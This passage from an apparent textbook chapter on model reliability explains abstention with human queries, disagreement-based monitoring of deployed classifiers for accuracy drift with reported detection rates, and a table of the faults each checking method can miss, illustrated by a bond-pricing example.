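The person's answers can reduce later abstentions. In the earlier example of two labellers with known error ceilings, the ceilings left four possible labellings of ten items. All four gave the same labels to six items, and in each, labeller A was wrong on exactly one of the other four items. The system can therefore label the six itself and ask the person about the rest one at a time, which takes at most three questions. Once the person contradicts A, A's labels for the remaining items must be right. If the person agrees with A three times, A must be wrong on the fourth item.

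If there are N feasible models and the person is always right, the system needs at most N − 1 questions, because each answer rules out at least one model. "Knows what it knows" learning builds on this idea. It requires a learner to give either an accurate answer or the output "I don't know", and limits how often it may give the latter. With neural networks, N is usually far too large for the N − 1 limit to be useful.

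The guarantee fails if a false limit excludes the correct model. If, contrary to the stated ceilings, both labellers were wrong about one of the six items they agreed on, all four labellings would contain that mistake and the system would not flag it. The guarantee also weakens when developers train a few networks to represent the whole feasible set, because those networks may give the same answer where other feasible models would differ.

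New conditions can cause two problems. Unfamiliar inputs may make the feasible models give different answers, which leads to more questions but not necessarily more mistakes. If the right answers change, the models may all keep giving the old ones.

### Watching for disagreement

Disagreement can also warn developers that a model's accuracy has fallen. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, monitor a classifier in three steps:

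1. Train a network whose last layer represents many slightly different classifiers, and use their average prediction as the model's answer.
2. Draw many small batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, record the highest rate at which any sampled classifier disagrees with the model.
3. Calculate the same number for each new batch during use, and raise an alarm if it is higher than 90% of the recorded values.

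If nothing has changed, about 10% of batches will still trigger an alarm. A hospital that checks one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets where they knew accuracy had fallen. With batches of 50, it detected the drop 99% of the time for tissue images from a different hospital, 74% for a new set of everyday photographs and 69% for heart-disease records. With batches of 10, the figures were 89%, 40% and 38%. The heart-disease results varied widely between training runs. An older method, Detectron, detected the drop more often in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data during use, which privacy rules may forbid.

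They also trained models on hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. The accuracy of a model trained on data from before 2018 hardly changed on later patients, and the monitor raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was less accurate on other age groups, and the monitor detected the change.

The monitor has no access to outcomes, so it can't detect every decline in the model's performance. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate but leaves the records at admission unchanged. The model then overestimates the risk of death, but the classifiers disagree no more than before. The method's guarantees therefore depend on assumptions about how conditions change.

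### Faults that each method can miss

| Method | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Predictions outside a true interval | Errors within the interval |
| Random audits | Common faults that auditors recognise | Rare faults and faults that auditors don't recognise |
| Consistency tests | Contradictions between related answers | Wrong answers that fit together |
| Withheld checks | Improvement limited to the trained checks | Faults that no check covers |
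| Exploration | Wrong rejections | Rare groups that the sample doesn't include |
| Abstention | Questions that the known limits leave open | Wrong answers on which all feasible models agree |
| Disagreement monitoring | Inputs that make plausible models disagree | Changes in the right answers when the inputs look the same |

Some faults can go undetected by nearly all of these methods. Suppose a model prices every bond 0.25 too high, but its prices stay within dealers' quotes. For example, it values a bond at 99.75 when the fair price is 99.50 and dealers quote 99.20 and 99.80. Identical bonds still get identical prices, and other plausible models won't give different prices if they share the error.

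Trades could reveal the error of 0.25. If trade prices typically differ from fair value by 0.50 in either direction, the average of 100 independent trades has a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect it. But trades are also selective labels. The bonds that trade may differ from those that don't, and the error could remain hidden for a bond that never trades.
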